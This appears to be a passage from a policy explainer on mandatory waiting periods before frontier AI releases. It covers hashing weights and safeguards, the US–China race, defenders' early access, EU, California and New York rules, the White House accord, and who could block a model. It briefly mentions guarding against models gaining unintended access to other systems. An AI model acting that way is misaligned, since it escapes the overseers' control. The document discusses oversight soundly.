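Under annawang's rule, every new checkpoint has its own waiting period. That protects against late changes, but it could discourage repairs. Suppose testers find a dangerous fault on day 55 of a 60-day wait. Because any repair would restart the wait, the developer has an incentive to argue that the fault is minor. A better rule might allow a shorter wait for a limited repair, as long as outside evaluators confirmed that the rest of the model's behaviour had not changed.

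A hash of the weights also leaves out classifiers, standing instructions and tools. Anthropic could replace every filter around a model without changing the model's hash. For public release, the developer would have to file hashes of that software too, and say which changes required new tests. Otherwise the gate would barely cover the safeguards, which developers tend to change last.

### What if rivals do not wait?

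Anthropic cannot slow down for long without consequences if its competitors continue. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading US developers are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A federal law would apply to Anthropic's American rivals but not its Chinese ones.

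If Gould and Bostock are right, a 60-day wait would set American developers back about four months, a third to two-thirds of that lead. The lead would probably shrink by less than that. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier*, slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. How much China would slow depends on how much its developers rely on American work.

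In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the more important American advantage is computing power, in which the US leads China by about nine to one. As AI improves, more computing power means more AI systems doing research and more experiments running at once, so the US could make up lost time quickly. Parrack also considers how this could fail, for instance if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not, or if US export controls on chips stopped working.

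Lifland doubts that the US can make the risk very small by itself. He thinks that would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. But a wait of a month or two could give testers time to find faults in the next model, even if it did little to change the long-term race.

### What if defenders need the model sooner?

A strong new model can find software flaws before attackers do, so a delay may leave systems exposed for longer. The harm depends on what the rule blocks. Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait would apply only to building better AI, so security teams could use the model during that time. annawang's rule would let a developer's own staff use the model for safety testing but not for defence, except in an emergency. The auditor could then release one named checkpoint for use against a specific incident, and a public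 body would later confirm or revoke the decision.

Patel's proposal would give defenders the model early, along with everyone else. A staged release, in which selected security teams get access first, might serve defenders better. The model would still be deployed before testing had finished, so access should go to organisations that can contain it and report what it does.

Waiting also harms defenders less when attackers cannot get a comparable model. If a rival has already released one, the delay does more harm, and a regulator would need some discretion to shorten it.

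### What the law requires

No rule in the table makes developers hold a model back for a minimum period, as of December 2026.

| Rule | What it asks for | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A risk assessment and a report to the EU's AI Office; adequate time for evaluation, with 20 business days as an example | The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses |
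| California's Senate Bill 53 | A published safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Fines, but no approval before release |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar disclosures, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Fines, but no approval before release |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary safety standards and independent audits | None |

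The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. This power applies to the EU market, so a company could withdraw a model there and continue to sell it elsewhere. It is less clear how far the Act applies to a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

California's law requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they review risks and safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, as well as before releasing it. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

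Hiscott and Hendrycks report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the accord covers independent audits and protection against models gaining unintended access to other systems, and that President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Even if an audit under the accord found serious problems, it would not give anyone the legal power to delay a launch.

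### Who could stop a release?

In the United States, the developer normally decides, though the federal government can sometimes intervene with powers meant for other purposes. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order citing undefined national security concerns led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order worked much like a recall, but the government had published no test that the models had to pass.

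Congress could create a more regular power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would let Washington block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, but would override state AI laws. Amodei was still asking for this power to block models at the end of November. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting federal law to be mainly a floor that states can build on, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with it. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

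Amodei suggested that CAISSI, the government's AI testing centre, could decide when a pause is justified. The centre would need enough staff to test every major model. If three developers each released one every 60 days, it would receive about 18 a year. Testing each for 20 business days would take one team 360 business days, but a year has only about 260, even before holidays are subtracted.

The law would also have to specify what happens if the centre has not finished testing when the wait ends. If the release could go ahead by default, a developer might gain by answering questions slowly. If the model stayed blocked, a shortage of testers could hold up safe models for months. As a compromise, the law could extend the wait automatically when the developer had caused the delay, and otherwise require the centre to give a written reason for each extension.
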